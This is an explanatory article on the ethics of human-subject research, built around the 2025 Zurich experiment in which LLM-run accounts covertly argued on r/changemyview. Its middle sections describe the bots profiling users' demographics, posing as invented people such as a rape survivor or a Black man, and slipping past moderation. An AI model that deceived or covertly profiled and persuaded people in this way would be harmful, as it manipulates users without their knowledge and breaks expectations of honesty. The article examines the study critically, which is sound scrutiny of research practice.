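# The ethics of covert experiments on AI persuasion, and the 2025 Reddit study

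## What do the rules of human-subject research protect, and why does AI persuasion test them?

In a covert experiment, the subjects do not know they are being studied. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran one on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state a view and invite others to argue against it. The researchers posted arguments written by large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on text and write replies to prompts. They wanted to measure how well LLMs persuade people in real debate. They did not tell the forum's users, so the experiment conflicted with rules for human-subject research that are decades older than LLMs.

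The rules of human-subject research began in medicine. The Nuremberg code, from the war crimes trials after the Second World War, gave courts a standard for judging physicians and scientists who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, and it became the model for many later codes. In the United States, researchers in the Tuskegee syphilis study followed the untreated course of the disease in poor, rural black men, and kept effective treatment from them long after it became generally available. A 1974 law created a national commission to identify the ethical principles that should govern biomedical and behavioural research.

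### The Belmont principles

The commission published its answer, the Belmont Report, on April 18, 1979, after nearly four years of monthly meetings. The report, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) hosts online as *Read the Belmont Report*, sets out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

Respect for persons requires researchers to treat people as capable of making their own decisions and to protect those who are less able to do so, such as young children or people with a severe mental disability. The commission considered it disrespectful to withhold information that someone needs for a sound judgment, unless there are compelling reasons. In most research, respect for persons means that people take part voluntarily and know enough about the study to decide.

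The commission treated beneficence as an obligation, not just as kindness. It gave two rules, which were to do no harm and to make the possible benefits as large and the possible harms as small as the research allows. These rules can conflict, because finding out what harms people may expose someone to harm. Under this principle, a researcher testing persuasive messages would prefer topics on which changing someone's mind can do little damage, provided the researcher could use them to answer the research question equally well.

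Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits. In the nineteenth century, poor ward patients served as research subjects while private patients received most of the improved care. The commission therefore wanted researchers to check whether they had chosen a group for reasons tied to the problem under study, or simply because its members were easy to reach or manipulate. Users of a public internet forum are very easy to reach, so a researcher who experiments on them should give another reason for choosing them.

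In a footnote, the commission declined to make policy on "social experimentation", a term it did not define. It said the problems of such research might differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioural research, and left the matter to a successor body. An experiment that tries to change individual people's opinions and counts the successes looks like behavioural research, which the principles plainly cover. But planting comments in a community's discussions also changes the place where other people talk. The three principles give less guidance on that because they deal mostly with individual subjects.

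### Consent, deception and review

Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part in a study after learning what it involves. Suppose a psychologist studying how a sleepless night affects memory tells volunteers what they will do, what discomfort to expect and that they may leave at any time. If they understand this and agree without pressure, they have given informed consent. The commission identified the same three elements (information, comprehension and voluntariness). It suggested that researchers disclose enough information for a "reasonable volunteer", someone who knows that the procedure is not necessary for their own care, to decide whether to take part.

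Deception means giving subjects false beliefs about a study or about whom they are dealing with, through false statements or deliberate concealment. For example, a researcher deceives volunteers by telling them that a study is about reading speed when it tests whether they remember the advertisements beside the text. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* treats the consent process in such studies as incomplete because the researcher usually withholds some or all of the true purpose, along with the risk of the deception itself.

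The Belmont commission accepted incomplete disclosure on three conditions. The concealment must be necessary to the goals of the research, the undisclosed risks must be no more than minimal, and there must be an adequate plan for debriefing subjects, where appropriate, and for giving them the results. It added that researchers should answer direct questions about the research truthfully, and should distinguish studies that disclosure would ruin from those it would only make less convenient. *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct*, the professional code for American psychologists, similarly allows deception only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective method without deception is feasible. It also prohibits deceiving people about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.

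Some deception is compatible with a form of consent. In authorised deception, subjects agree in advance to a study knowing that the researchers will withhold or misstate some facts. A consent form might read: "We cannot tell you the full purpose of this study until it is over, and some of what you hear may be untrue." The Common Rule, the main US regulation on human-subject research, exempts certain brief and harmless behavioural studies on adults from most of its requirements. But a study that deceives people about its nature or purpose loses the exemption unless they have agreed beforehand to being unaware or misled (HHS, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018).

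In a debriefing after the study, researchers tell subjects what they did and correct any false beliefs the study left. In the reading-speed example, the researcher would explain that he was studying memory for advertisements. The psychologists' code requires researchers to explain any deception as early as is feasible, and no later than the end of data collection, and to let participants withdraw their data. Withdrawing data gives participants back some control, but it is a weak substitute for refusing at the start, because they have already gone through the experiment.

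An ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, reviews research on people before it starts. If a psychologist proposes to show volunteers distressing photographs, the committee might approve the plan, reject it, or require milder photographs and a clearer warning. Under the Common Rule, a board has at least five members, including one whose main concerns lie outside science and one with no other tie to the institution. To approve a study, it must find, among other things, that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. It should not count any long-range effects of applying that knowledge as risks. A board reviewing a persuasion study would therefore weigh what the messages may do to the people who read them, but not the chance that a propagandist later learns from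 the results.

Under the US Common Rule, human subjects also include any living person about whom a researcher obtains information, for research, by communicating with them or manipulating their surroundings. Someone who replies to a comment planted by a researcher fits this definition, even though the exchange is public. People whose old forum posts are merely read usually do not, because the posts are already public. The rule applies to research that the US government conducts, supports or regulates, so it does not automatically bind a Swiss university, but its terms are commonly used well beyond the United States.

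Minimal risk is risk no greater than that of ordinary life or routine examinations. University of Nevada, Reno's *351. Research Risks* gives the example of drawing a small amount of blood from a healthy person, which is no more dangerous in a study than at a check-up. A finding of minimal risk can allow lighter review and, if further legal conditions are met, research without consent.

The minimal-risk standard is also awkward to apply to persuasion. People meet arguments from strangers every day, many of them bad or dishonest, so one more adds almost no risk compared with daily life. But the University of Portland's *Minimal Risk* adds another criterion: the project must not cause, or try to cause, a significant and long-term negative change in a participant's behaviour, including their attitudes toward themselves and others. A persuasion experiment is designed to change attitudes. Whether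 it meets the Portland criterion depends on how long the change lasts and whether it is for the worse. A committee may find it hard to judge whether a change is for the worse when the subject is, say, immigration or abortion.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether the means are fair or unfair. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. A doctor who shows a patient the evidence for a vaccine is persuading without manipulating. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how a character called Irving could manipulate his friend Tonya into choosing the option he prefers. He could make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his, which most people would call gaslighting, or he could threaten to sulk and withdraw his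 friendship if she chooses otherwise, which is emotional blackmail.

Philosophers disagree about what such tactics have in common. One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason, but some cases do not fit. A politician might scatter biblical references through his speeches so that religious voters will conclude that he is like them. He seems to be manipulating them, yet his plan works only if they reason from what they hear. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a philosophical paper on the concept, the most influential account treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something in a way that breaks what he himself takes to be the proper norms. The paper rejects this account, though it credits it with explaining many standard cases and avoiding counterexamples that defeated its rivals. There is also an argument that a speaker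 can manipulate with good reasons alone, by deliberately leaving out information that the listener might regard as relevant.

The disagreement matters for AI-written comments. Suppose an LLM writes a sound argument for raising the driving age and opens it with "I have been an emergency nurse for twenty years." The claim is false, and the comment borrows authority from it, so on most accounts that part of its influence is manipulation. The case is harder without the invented nurse. What the comment says is then honest, and the only thing readers don't know is that an AI wrote it for an experiment. A reader who thinks arguments should be judged only on their merits may find nothing manipulative in this, but one who uses the forum to talk with other people would probably consider the authorship relevant. On the view that omissions can manipulate, that is enough to make the comment suspect.

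### How researchers measure persuasion

AI developers measure how persuasive their models are partly to learn whether someone could use them for fraud or large-scale political influence. Government institutes that evaluate AI systems need similar knowledge to advise on policy and check developers' claims. Academics often want to know why the messages work. Goel (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, explains that if the messages persuade because of their quality, AI could spread accurate information widely, but almost anyone could spread falsehoods just as easily. If they persuade because people trust AI as a neutral source, the effect could fade as public attitudes change.

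Much of this research uses survey experiments, in which researchers recruit people who know they are taking part in a study, randomly assign them to different messages or conversations, and compare their answers to a questionnaire. Goel's own study, which appeared as a preprint, is one of these. Every participant discussed a false or unsupported belief with the AI model ChatGPT-4o for five rounds or five minutes. The researchers varied only whom the participants thought they were talking to: a human expert, ChatGPT or a layperson. Certainty in the false beliefs fell overall, with exceptions for Republican-aligned beliefs about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines, and 29% of participants moved from an inaccurate position to a more accurate one.

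In a field experiment, by contrast, researchers randomise what happens to people in their ordinary surroundings and observe what they do. A political scientist might send different letters to different households before an election, then check the public record of who voted. The recipients may not know that anyone is comparing them, but a field experiment can also be open. Researchers could announce an experiment on a forum and still run it there.

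Researchers usually run field experiments for ecological validity, the degree to which a study's conditions match the real situation it is meant to describe. Goel points out that much of the existing research leaves out the incivility, partisan hostility, group threats and misinformation of ordinary life, and that some evidence suggests persuasion is harder in hostile settings. Her own study corrected factual claims, such as the claim that immigrants commit more crimes than US citizens, and did not test deeper attitudes. A person can give up that claim and still think there is too much immigration. Her participants' changes of mind are stronger evidence about polite, focused conversations inside a study than about what the same model would achieve in a quarrel between strangers.

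### The conflict between consent and realism

Ecological validity also depends on what people know. To get honest consent for a study of AI persuasion, researchers would tell participants that they are being watched, that the other party is an AI, and that it will try to change their minds. Knowing any of these facts might alter the result. A forewarned person may argue harder to avoid looking gullible, or give way more easily to help the researchers. Targets of real influence campaigns usually know none of this, so an experiment on fully informed volunteers could overstate or understate the danger.

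Some evidence suggests that the second fact, the identity of the speaker, makes a difference. Goel reports that participants' beliefs shifted more when they thought they were talking to a human expert, but not when the speaker was labeled as ChatGPT. She also describes some evidence that people find AI messages more persuasive than human ones until they learn the source, and then become somewhat averse to them. Her experiment could not show how knowing about a study affects persuasion, because everyone in it knew they were being studied. It does show that researchers can test the effect of the speaker's identity without keeping the whole study secret. Her study deceived many participants about who was speaking, but they had all joined the experiment.

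A researcher can remove people's remaining awareness only by hiding the experiment from them, and people cannot agree to an experiment they do not know about. Authorised deception does not solve this problem, because people who have agreed to be told some untruths in a study still know they are in one and may be on guard.

In a medical challenge study, doctors deliberately expose healthy volunteers to a pathogen, for instance to test a vaccine. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, use the term "social challenge studies" for online research that exposes people to the harm under investigation, such as conspiracy theories or automated accounts. They borrow standards from the medical case. Researchers should, for example, show that no other method would give equivalent results, keep the exposure as small as possible, and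 guard against spread to third parties. The parallel fails on consent, because a volunteer who knows which virus is in the syringe can still catch it, while a person who knows that the emergency nurse is an invention will probably not defer to her.

Manipulation research differs from most studies that use deception because the deception is part of what it studies. The researcher who lied about reading speed did so to protect his measurement of memory for advertisements, and with some ingenuity he might have managed without the lie. A researcher who wants to know how well invented identities persuade has to use them, because an experiment without them would answer a different question.

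Manipulation research has an unusually strong case for meeting the Belmont Report's first condition for incomplete disclosure, that concealment be truly necessary, but an unusually weak one for meeting the second, that the hidden risks be no more than minimal. The researchers are hiding an attempt to manipulate the subject, and if it succeeds, it causes the harm that makes the question worth studying. Mild manipulation plausibly does little damage on some minor topics, but the milder and safer it is, the less the experiment reveals about severe and dangerous manipulation.

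Debriefing, the third condition, is hard to carry out on the open internet. A laboratory researcher can explain the deception before the volunteer goes home. On a forum, people use pseudonyms and may leave at any time, and many read without posting. Sen and colleagues note that guidelines for internet research recognise the practical limits of debriefing in large or anonymous online studies. A researcher can message the users who replied to a planted comment but cannot identify those who read it without replying, including any whose minds it changed.

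## What did the Zurich researchers do on r/changemyview, and how did people respond?

In 2025, r/changemyview had about 3.8 million members. Its rules ban bots and undisclosed AI-generated text. The person who starts a discussion by stating a view is called the original poster, or OP.

The Zurich researchers described the forum and their method in an anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, written while the experiment was still running. Anyone who replies directly to the original poster (OP) must challenge or question at least one part of the stated view. Further down the thread, people may also agree with the OP or argue with each other. The OP gives a delta to any comment in the thread that convinces them to reconsider or modify their view.

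In one discussion reproduced in the abstract, an OP proposed higher pay for teachers of subjects that are hard to staff. A user objected that market principles don't belong in public education, and the OP answered that the US military already pays more for certain skills. The user then suggested raising all teachers' pay instead. The OP called this a good argument and awarded a delta. The OP had accepted a different remedy for the shortage, but may well have still believed that a physics teacher is harder to replace than an English teacher. A delta means that someone says a comment changed their view, but the change can be small.

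Deltas are convenient for experiments because users award them in public, without a questionnaire. The researchers also had an ethical reason for choosing the forum. *META*, the moderators' public post about the experiment, quotes them as calling it "an ethical scenario, where people ask for arguments against views they hold" (CMV Mod Team, 2025). This reason has some merit, since an OP on r/changemyview has asked strangers for counterarguments and someone reading election news has not. But the OP asked on a forum that bans undisclosed bots, and did not agree to take part in research by asking for an argument.

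### The posting system

The researchers thought that earlier experiments on AI persuasion were too artificial, partly because many used paid participants who knew someone was observing them. Their own system found posts on the forum, wrote replies and published them in six steps, mostly using LLMs.

The system first filtered out any new post that required knowledge of events after December 2023, when the training data of at least one of the models ended. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model made by Anthropic, checked each post using a web search. This filter would remove a post about last week's election debate but keep the one about teachers' pay.

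Next, the system randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. It grouped the posts by topic and readability and balanced the assignment across these groups. Otherwise, one condition might by chance have received most of the posts about films, for example, and another most of the posts about abortion, where people probably change their minds less easily.

In the generic condition, the LLMs saw only the title and text of the post. In the personalised condition, they also received guesses about the OP's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. In the third, community-aligned condition, the researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on comments that had won deltas before the experiment began, so that its replies would match the forum's style and unwritten norms.

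The third step, profiling, applied only to the personalised condition. An LLM inferred the five attributes from the OP's last 100 posts and comments. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* includes part of the researchers' instructions. For example, the LLM had to place the OP in one of six age bands or answer "unknown". The instructions listed possible clues, such as regional slang, mentions of local sports teams and references to a first job. The researchers reportedly also told the model, falsely, that the users had consented. The abstract gives no figure for how often the guesses were right, and the researchers could hardly have checked them without asking the OPs.

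The system then drafted 16 candidate replies to each post. In the generic and personalised conditions, it used a mixture of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In the community-aligned condition, the fine-tuned model, a version of GPT-4o, wrote all the drafts.

In the fifth step, another LLM compared the drafts in pairs in a knockout tournament. With 16 drafts, this takes 15 comparisons. The OP saw only the winning draft. The experiment therefore tested a whole system for writing and selecting arguments, and someone who pastes in a chatbot's first counterargument may get weaker results.

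Finally, a semi-automated account posted the winning reply after a random delay. The delays ranged from 10 minutes to three hours and clustered around 15 minutes. A two-hundred-word reply posted within seconds would probably have revealed the automation.

The one human check was a team member who, according to the abstract, reviewed every comment to make sure that nothing harmful or unethical was posted. The researchers later told the moderators the same, and added that they had not written any of the comments themselves. The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) reports the researchers' estimate that their accounts averaged about 10 to 15 posts a day. A reviewer had time to read each comment closely at that rate, so the ones that later caused outrage were probably not approved in haste. It seems more likely that the reviewer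 was looking for abuse or dangerous advice and did not consider a false life story harmful.

### Invented identities

Many of the comments were written in the voice of an invented person. The moderators' list includes a victim of rape, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement, and a patient who received poor care in a foreign hospital. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* adds doctors, lawyers, veterans, and a surrogate mother who argued against a ban on paid surrogacy.

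404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduced some of these comments. In February 2025, one account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape in a reply to a post about sexual violence against men. The supposed survivor said he had been 15 and the woman 22, more than twenty years earlier. He wrote that he was "not especially traumatized" and contrasted himself with women he had known whom rape had changed deeply. He used his experience as evidence that women suffer more from sexual violence than men do.

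The survivor persona matters much more to this argument than the emergency nurse does to the one about the driving age, because the survivor supplies most of the evidence, while the argument about young drivers would be sound without the nurse. Another account wrote "as a Black man" that algorithms and media companies not owned by Black people had made Black Lives Matter famous. The claim about the media does not depend on who makes it, but a reader might hesitate to dismiss it, or to suspect prejudice, when the speaker appears to be Black.

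Some comments were disturbing even without a persona. The moderators cite one that accused members of a religious group of causing the deaths of hundreds of innocent people. The Decoder describes an account that argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. The experiment's design may partly explain this, because a direct reply on r/changemyview must oppose the original poster. A bot that answers a moderate post therefore has to argue for something less moderate or dispute a minor point. A human user can skip a post they do not want to oppose, but the system, as the researchers described it, screened posts only by how recent the knowledge needed to answer them was.

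*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence about the personas. Jaidka and Ahmed used an LLM, Llama 3.3, to label an archive of 1,532 AI-written comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release after the disclosure. By these labels, 42.9% of the comments used an invented first-person identity, such as a profession, a nationality or being a survivor. The labels also covered identity targeting, meaning references to the social group, politics or experiences of the person addressed. Either or both appeared in 67.2% of the comments.

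The 67.2% figure probably overstates how often the bots appealed to an OP's own identity. The paper's examples of targeting include a comment that mentions teenagers and one that mentions American tourists and Europeans, but the OP may not have belonged to any of these groups. The 42.9% figure is more useful for judging the deception, because an LLM has no profession, nationality or past, and any claim it makes to have one is false.

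Jaidka and Ahmed also report that 64.7% of the comments claimed authority from personal experience, while only 3.9% cited formal credentials. The share claiming experience can be larger than the share with invented identities because a speaker can claim experience without saying who they are ("I've watched this happen to friends"). If the labels are right, the invented speakers were usually people who had seen or lived through something, and seldom experts with degrees. References to outside sources, such as laws and research reports, were more common than claims of personal experience, appearing in 74.8% of the comments.

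The reliability of these percentages depends on how well Jaidka and Ahmed checked the labels behind them. For the identity labels, they reviewed 50 positive and 50 negative cases and found no systematic errors. For the authority labels, which include the 64.7% figure, they relied on an earlier validation of the same coding scheme. They checked a third set of labels, for cognitive biases, most carefully, with two people assessing 400 cases. The most frequent bias, found in 43.8% of comments, was the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Vivid personal stories encourage this habit. They also describe confirmation bias as especially prevalent, but by their own counts it appeared in 24.4% of comments, fifth among the eight biases.

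Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the bots relied on authority far more than human users of the forum do. The comparison is indirect because the human figures come from earlier studies of r/changemyview, not from people who replied in the same threads. Differences in topic or in the choice of comments could therefore account for some of the gap. Jaidka and Ahmed name a comparison within threads as a priority for future work.

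The personas, which were false claims about who wrote a comment, were distinct from the personalised condition, in which the LLM received a profile of the original poster. The Decoder suggests that the invented identities belonged to that condition. Nobody outside the team can check this directly, because the archive does not record which condition each comment came from, but it is unlikely. If each condition supplied about a third of the comments, personalisation alone could not have produced invented identities in 42.9% of all comments. The community-aligned model may also have produced some, because it had learned from successful comments by people, who often argue from their own lives.

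The researchers also did not vary the personas deliberately. Their conditions differed in the information the LLM received about the OP and in how it was trained to write. They did not compare bots that could invent a life story with bots that could not, so the experiment could not measure how much a false identity adds to an argument. This weakens the case that the deception was necessary. They could have compared generic, personalised and community-aligned replies while telling the models never to claim a human past, and readers would still have been unaware that an AI was writing.

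### Counting the comments and accounts

Reports of the experiment give different totals, partly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1,061 posts | Posts that the researchers had commented on when they wrote the abstract; they analysed 478 after discarding deleted posts | *Can AI Change Your View?* |
| 1,532 comments | The archive released after the disclosure | Jaidka and Ahmed |
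| About 1,700 comments | The moderators' total | The Washington Post |
| 1,783 comments | The total over roughly four months | The Decoder |
| 34 accounts | Accounts that the researchers tried to launch | The Washington Post |
| 33 accounts | Authors in the archive; the introduction to the same paper gives 34 | Jaidka and Ahmed |
| 13 accounts | Accounts still active when the moderators published their list | CMV Mod Team |

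Nobody seems to have reconciled the comment totals. Deleted threads may explain part of the difference. The archive also covers five subreddits (individual forums on Reddit), so it must include some comments that the accounts made outside r/changemyview.

The researchers said that Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of their 34 accounts within the first two weeks, and the experiment continued with the remaining 13. The owner of a shadow-banned account can still read the forum, but other users cannot see what the account posts. A Reddit spokesperson also said, in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed the study.

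The platform was fairly good at spotting the bots, though not good enough to stop the experiment. The users appear to have done worse. According to the abstract, no one on r/changemyview raised a concern that an AI had written the comments. The researchers took this as a sign of how well AI-run accounts could blend into a community. But the forum's rules restrict such accusations. When the moderators disclosed the experiment, they had to explain that Rule 3 would not prevent users from discussing the fake accounts under that post. Some original posters may have kept their suspicions to themselves or stopped replying.

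### Disclosure and complaint

According to Jaidka and Ahmed, the researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. They presented the message as a disclosure step in a study that the university's review board had approved. They said they had used several accounts without disclosing that an AI wrote the comments, because disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the study was crucial because the topic was so important. They also supplied a list of accounts and a link to a first draft of their results, in which the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones.

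The moderators replied that they would have refused permission if anyone had asked. One of them told Retraction Watch, in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, that the team was happy to help researchers who approached it beforehand, and pointed to a list of studies in which the forum had taken part. The moderators objected that the Zurich researchers had manipulated members of the forum instead of only observing them, and had not asked first. The same moderator said that the bots had broken Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation by claiming to be Black or to have survived sexual assault.

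The moderators filed an ethics complaint with the University of Zurich. They asked the university to:

- advise against publication and take any steps in its power to prevent it
- review how the study had won approval
- acknowledge the matter publicly and apologise to the forum's users
- commit to stronger oversight of AI experiments on people
- require researchers to get explicit permission from moderators before any study that involves interacting with users.

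The chair of the faculty's ethics committee replied that a careful investigation had taken place and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The chair said the committee would be stricter in future and would coordinate with communities before experiments. The chair added that the committee had no legal power to prevent publication, and that the university thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The moderators considered this response inadequate.

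The moderators told the forum's users about the experiment on 26 April, 40 days after the researchers had notified them. They wrote that they had waited to give the university time to respond to their complaint. Until then, the people who had argued with the bots and given them deltas had no way of knowing that they were bots. The American Psychological Association's ethics code, which did not bind the Zurich team, would have required an explanation to participants by the end of data collection. The researchers had written in their abstract that they would "appropriately disclose" the experiment to the community afterwards, but the users learned of it from the moderators.

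The moderators' post served as an improvised debriefing. It named the 13 active accounts. The moderators locked the bots' comments but left them up so that users could read them in context. The list omitted the accounts that Reddit had already removed, so users who had exchanged views with one of those could not have found out from it.

### The backlash and the researchers' defence

The post drew about 1,500 comments within days. Logan MacGregor, a moderator, told The Washington Post that he felt violated. He had left most other social media because of its hostility and had valued r/changemyview as a "safe human place" to exchange ideas. Yet he thought the researchers meant well and were right about the dangers of AI. Academics who study online communities condemned the experiment, and some argued that it had harmed users and the forum.

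The moderators also argued that the study was unnecessary. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were using a downloaded copy of r/changemyview, without experimenting on users who had not consented.

The researchers defended themselves on the forum through an account called LLMResearchTeam. Their main argument was that experiments with consent lack ecological validity. In a comment quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, they described the study as controlled and low-risk, and argued that its benefits substantially outweighed its risks. They added that anyone could already use LLMs in the same way for purposes such as manipulating elections or inciting hatred.

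The researchers also maintained that their presence on the forum had been negligible, because they made only 10 to 15 posts a day, compared with about 7,000 from the whole community. That is a fair reply to the worry that bots had flooded the forum, but it does little to address the effect on each original poster who received one of the comments. Someone who reads a reply from a supposed rape survivor is responding to that story, and the number of other posts on the forum doesn't affect whether it is true.

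The researchers also said in their defence that the university's ethics committee had reviewed and approved their approach. But the university said the committee had advised them to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules.

Reddit responded on Monday, 28 April. Ben Lee, its chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He wrote that neither the company nor the moderators had known about it in advance, so Reddit had evidently caught the 21 accounts as ordinary bots without realising they were part of a university study. Reddit had now banned every account associated with the study and was preparing "formal legal demands" against the university and the research team.

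A day later, the university announced that the researchers had decided "on their own accord" not to publish. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reported the same day that a university official had confirmed the formal warning to the principal investigator. The university also said that its authorities would investigate the incidents in detail and review how it assesses such studies. This inquiry was apparently separate from the one that the committee chair had already described to the moderators as complete.

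By 30 April, the draft of the results was no longer public at its original address. Retraction Watch had downloaded a copy and linked to that instead, so the abstract is still available even though the study never appeared in a journal.

The researchers then went further than they had in March, when they apologized for breaking a rule but claimed that the topic justified it. In a post to the forum's users, they offered a "full and deeply felt apology", expressed regret for the discomfort that the study may have caused, and said that they had permanently ended their use of the data. They still said that they had carried out the study in good faith. By 28 May, Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) had reported the apology and the decision not to publish, along with Reddit's plans to do more to verify that its users are human.

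According to Jaidka and Ahmed's chronology, data collection had already finished when the moderators first heard of the study, though they call it a "discontinued" experiment that the researchers halted after the backlash. The backlash stopped the researchers from publishing the study or using the data further, but only after users had already taken part.

### What is known of the outcome

According to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, the content of Reddit's legal demands was not public in late April 2025, and the university had not yet responded to them. As of October 2026, no outcome of the demands or of the investigation the university promised appears to be public in English or German.

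In September 2025, the faculty's ethics committee issued a guide for applicants, the University of Zurich's *Wegleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), which gives a partial view of what changed at the university. It contains nothing about consulting online communities or their moderators, although the committee may do this case by case. It also still allows group applications, which can cover several studies over up to four years, including some not yet planned in detail. The moderators had singled out this provision in their complaint as open to abuse.

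## What did the experiment find, and should its results be used?

The results remain available only in the researchers' abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, which has not been peer reviewed. For each condition, the researchers reported the share of comments that earned a delta, counting only the 478 posts that nobody had deleted. The human baseline is the share of ordinary users' direct replies to original posters that earned a delta.

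| Comments | Share earning a delta | 95% confidence interval | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 0.180 | 0.13 to 0.25 | 6.7 |
| Generic AI | 0.168 | 0.12 to 0.23 | 6.2 |
| Community-aligned AI | 0.090 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 3.3 |
| Human baseline | 0.027 | 0.02 to 0.03 | 1 |

The researchers' phrase "between three and six times" matches the rounded figures, since 0.09 and 0.18 are three and six times 0.03. The confidence intervals, which show how far chance alone could have moved each rate, allow a wider range. If the human rate was exactly 0.027, the personalised comments did between five and nine times as well, and the community-aligned ones between two and five times.

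The experiment was too small to show whether profiling the OPs made the bots more persuasive. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 160 posts, and the personalised comments earned 29 deltas to the generic comments' 27. Those figures are compatible with profiling having raised the rate of deltas by nine percentage points or lowered it by seven. Press coverage could easily give the impression that profiling helped. The Decoder, for instance, said in a subheading that personalised AI had "the highest persuasive power".

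The community-aligned comments did about half as well as the others, which is surprising because the researchers had trained that model on comments that had won deltas. If all the conditions were equally persuasive, chance would produce a gap this large in only about two to four of every hundred comparisons, so the gap is probably real. The CMV Mod Team complained in its public post that the researchers had used several LLMs for different parts of the study. That complaint is valid here because only the other two conditions used Claude and Llama, so the lower rate could come from the training or from the missing models. The complaint does not affect the comparison between generic and personalised comments, because both used the same mixture of models.

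### Bots and human commenters

The researchers assigned posts to the three AI conditions at random, so the posts in each condition should have been about equally hard to answer. But they did not randomly assign posts to AI or human commenters. People chose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in, and the baseline counts a hurried sentence the same as a reply that took an hour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) did randomise this comparison, assigning participants to an AI or a human persuader, and found that the AI was more persuasive.

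Effort probably explains some of the gap on r/changemyview. *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView* compares the forum's most successful persuaders with equally active users who changed fewer minds. The successful ones wrote longer comments, gave more outside evidence and argued back and forth more. In the archive that Jaidka and Ahmed studied, the bots' comments had a median length of 226 words, and most referred to outside sources. In length and sourcing, they were closer to the comments of the forum's most successful persuaders than to its average comment. The researchers did not report how the bots compared with human comments of similar length.

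The researchers also compared the AI comments with those of experienced users. For each person who had posted at least 30 comments on the forum in the year before the experiment, they calculated the share of comments that had earned a delta. The personalised condition's average exceeded the rates of 99.4% of these users and 98.2% of the "experts" among them, who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. The generic condition's average exceeded the rates of 96.5% of the experts, and the community-aligned condition's exceeded those of 75.4%. The comparison with experts is better evidence than the overall baseline, because people who have earned 30 deltas presumably put some thought into their replies.

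The researchers also wrote that the personalised result was "critically approaching thresholds that experts associate with the emergence of existential AI risks". A ranking by deltas cannot support a claim that large. The people in the ranking were users of one forum, and the original posters who judged them had asked to hear the other side. Persuading someone who has not asked, or who would lose something by agreeing, may be much harder.

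The baseline favored humans in one respect. The researchers credited a human comment with a delta if the OP awarded one anywhere in the replies that followed, so a person whose first comment failed to persuade could still succeed in a later reply. The bots rarely had that chance, since the archive contains 1,532 comments across 1,515 threads.

Speed might also have helped the bots. They usually replied about 15 minutes after a post appeared, when the OP was probably still reading and few people had made the obvious points. The researchers reported that their results held when they controlled for this delay, and were consistent across topics and levels of readability. If these checks were sound, early replies and easy topics don't fully explain the bots' success. But the researchers gave no figures for any of the three checks, and none of them accounted for effort or length.

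The topic check also does little to address a problem with the filter that kept the bots away from posts about recent events. The researchers did not say whether they applied it to the human baseline too. If they did not, only the human commenters had to argue about recent events, on which OPs may be slower to change their minds. A broad topic such as politics would include both those posts and posts about long-running issues such as the voting age, so similar results across topics would not reveal the difference.

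### Deleted posts and selected drafts

The researchers discarded 583 posts, or 55% of those they had commented on. Some original posters may have deleted a post because they were embarrassed to be losing the argument, which would hide some of the bots' successes, or because they disliked every reply, which would hide failures. Because these deletions could happen after a bot had commented, they may also have upset the balance that random assignment had created among the AI conditions. The researchers did not report how many posts each condition lost.

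The deletions may have inflated the ratio of the AI's success rate to the human rate a good deal, but they can hardly explain all of it. The analysed posts earned about 70 deltas. By a rough calculation, even if none of the discarded posts would have earned any, the rate over all 1,061 posts would be 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate. The Decoder's totals for the whole experiment, 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, give a rate of 7.7%.

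Each AI comment was also picked as the best of 16 drafts. This is realistic for studying propaganda, because a propaganda operation could do the same at little cost. It is less useful for judging whether an LLM argues better than a person, since few people write 16 replies to a stranger and post only the best.

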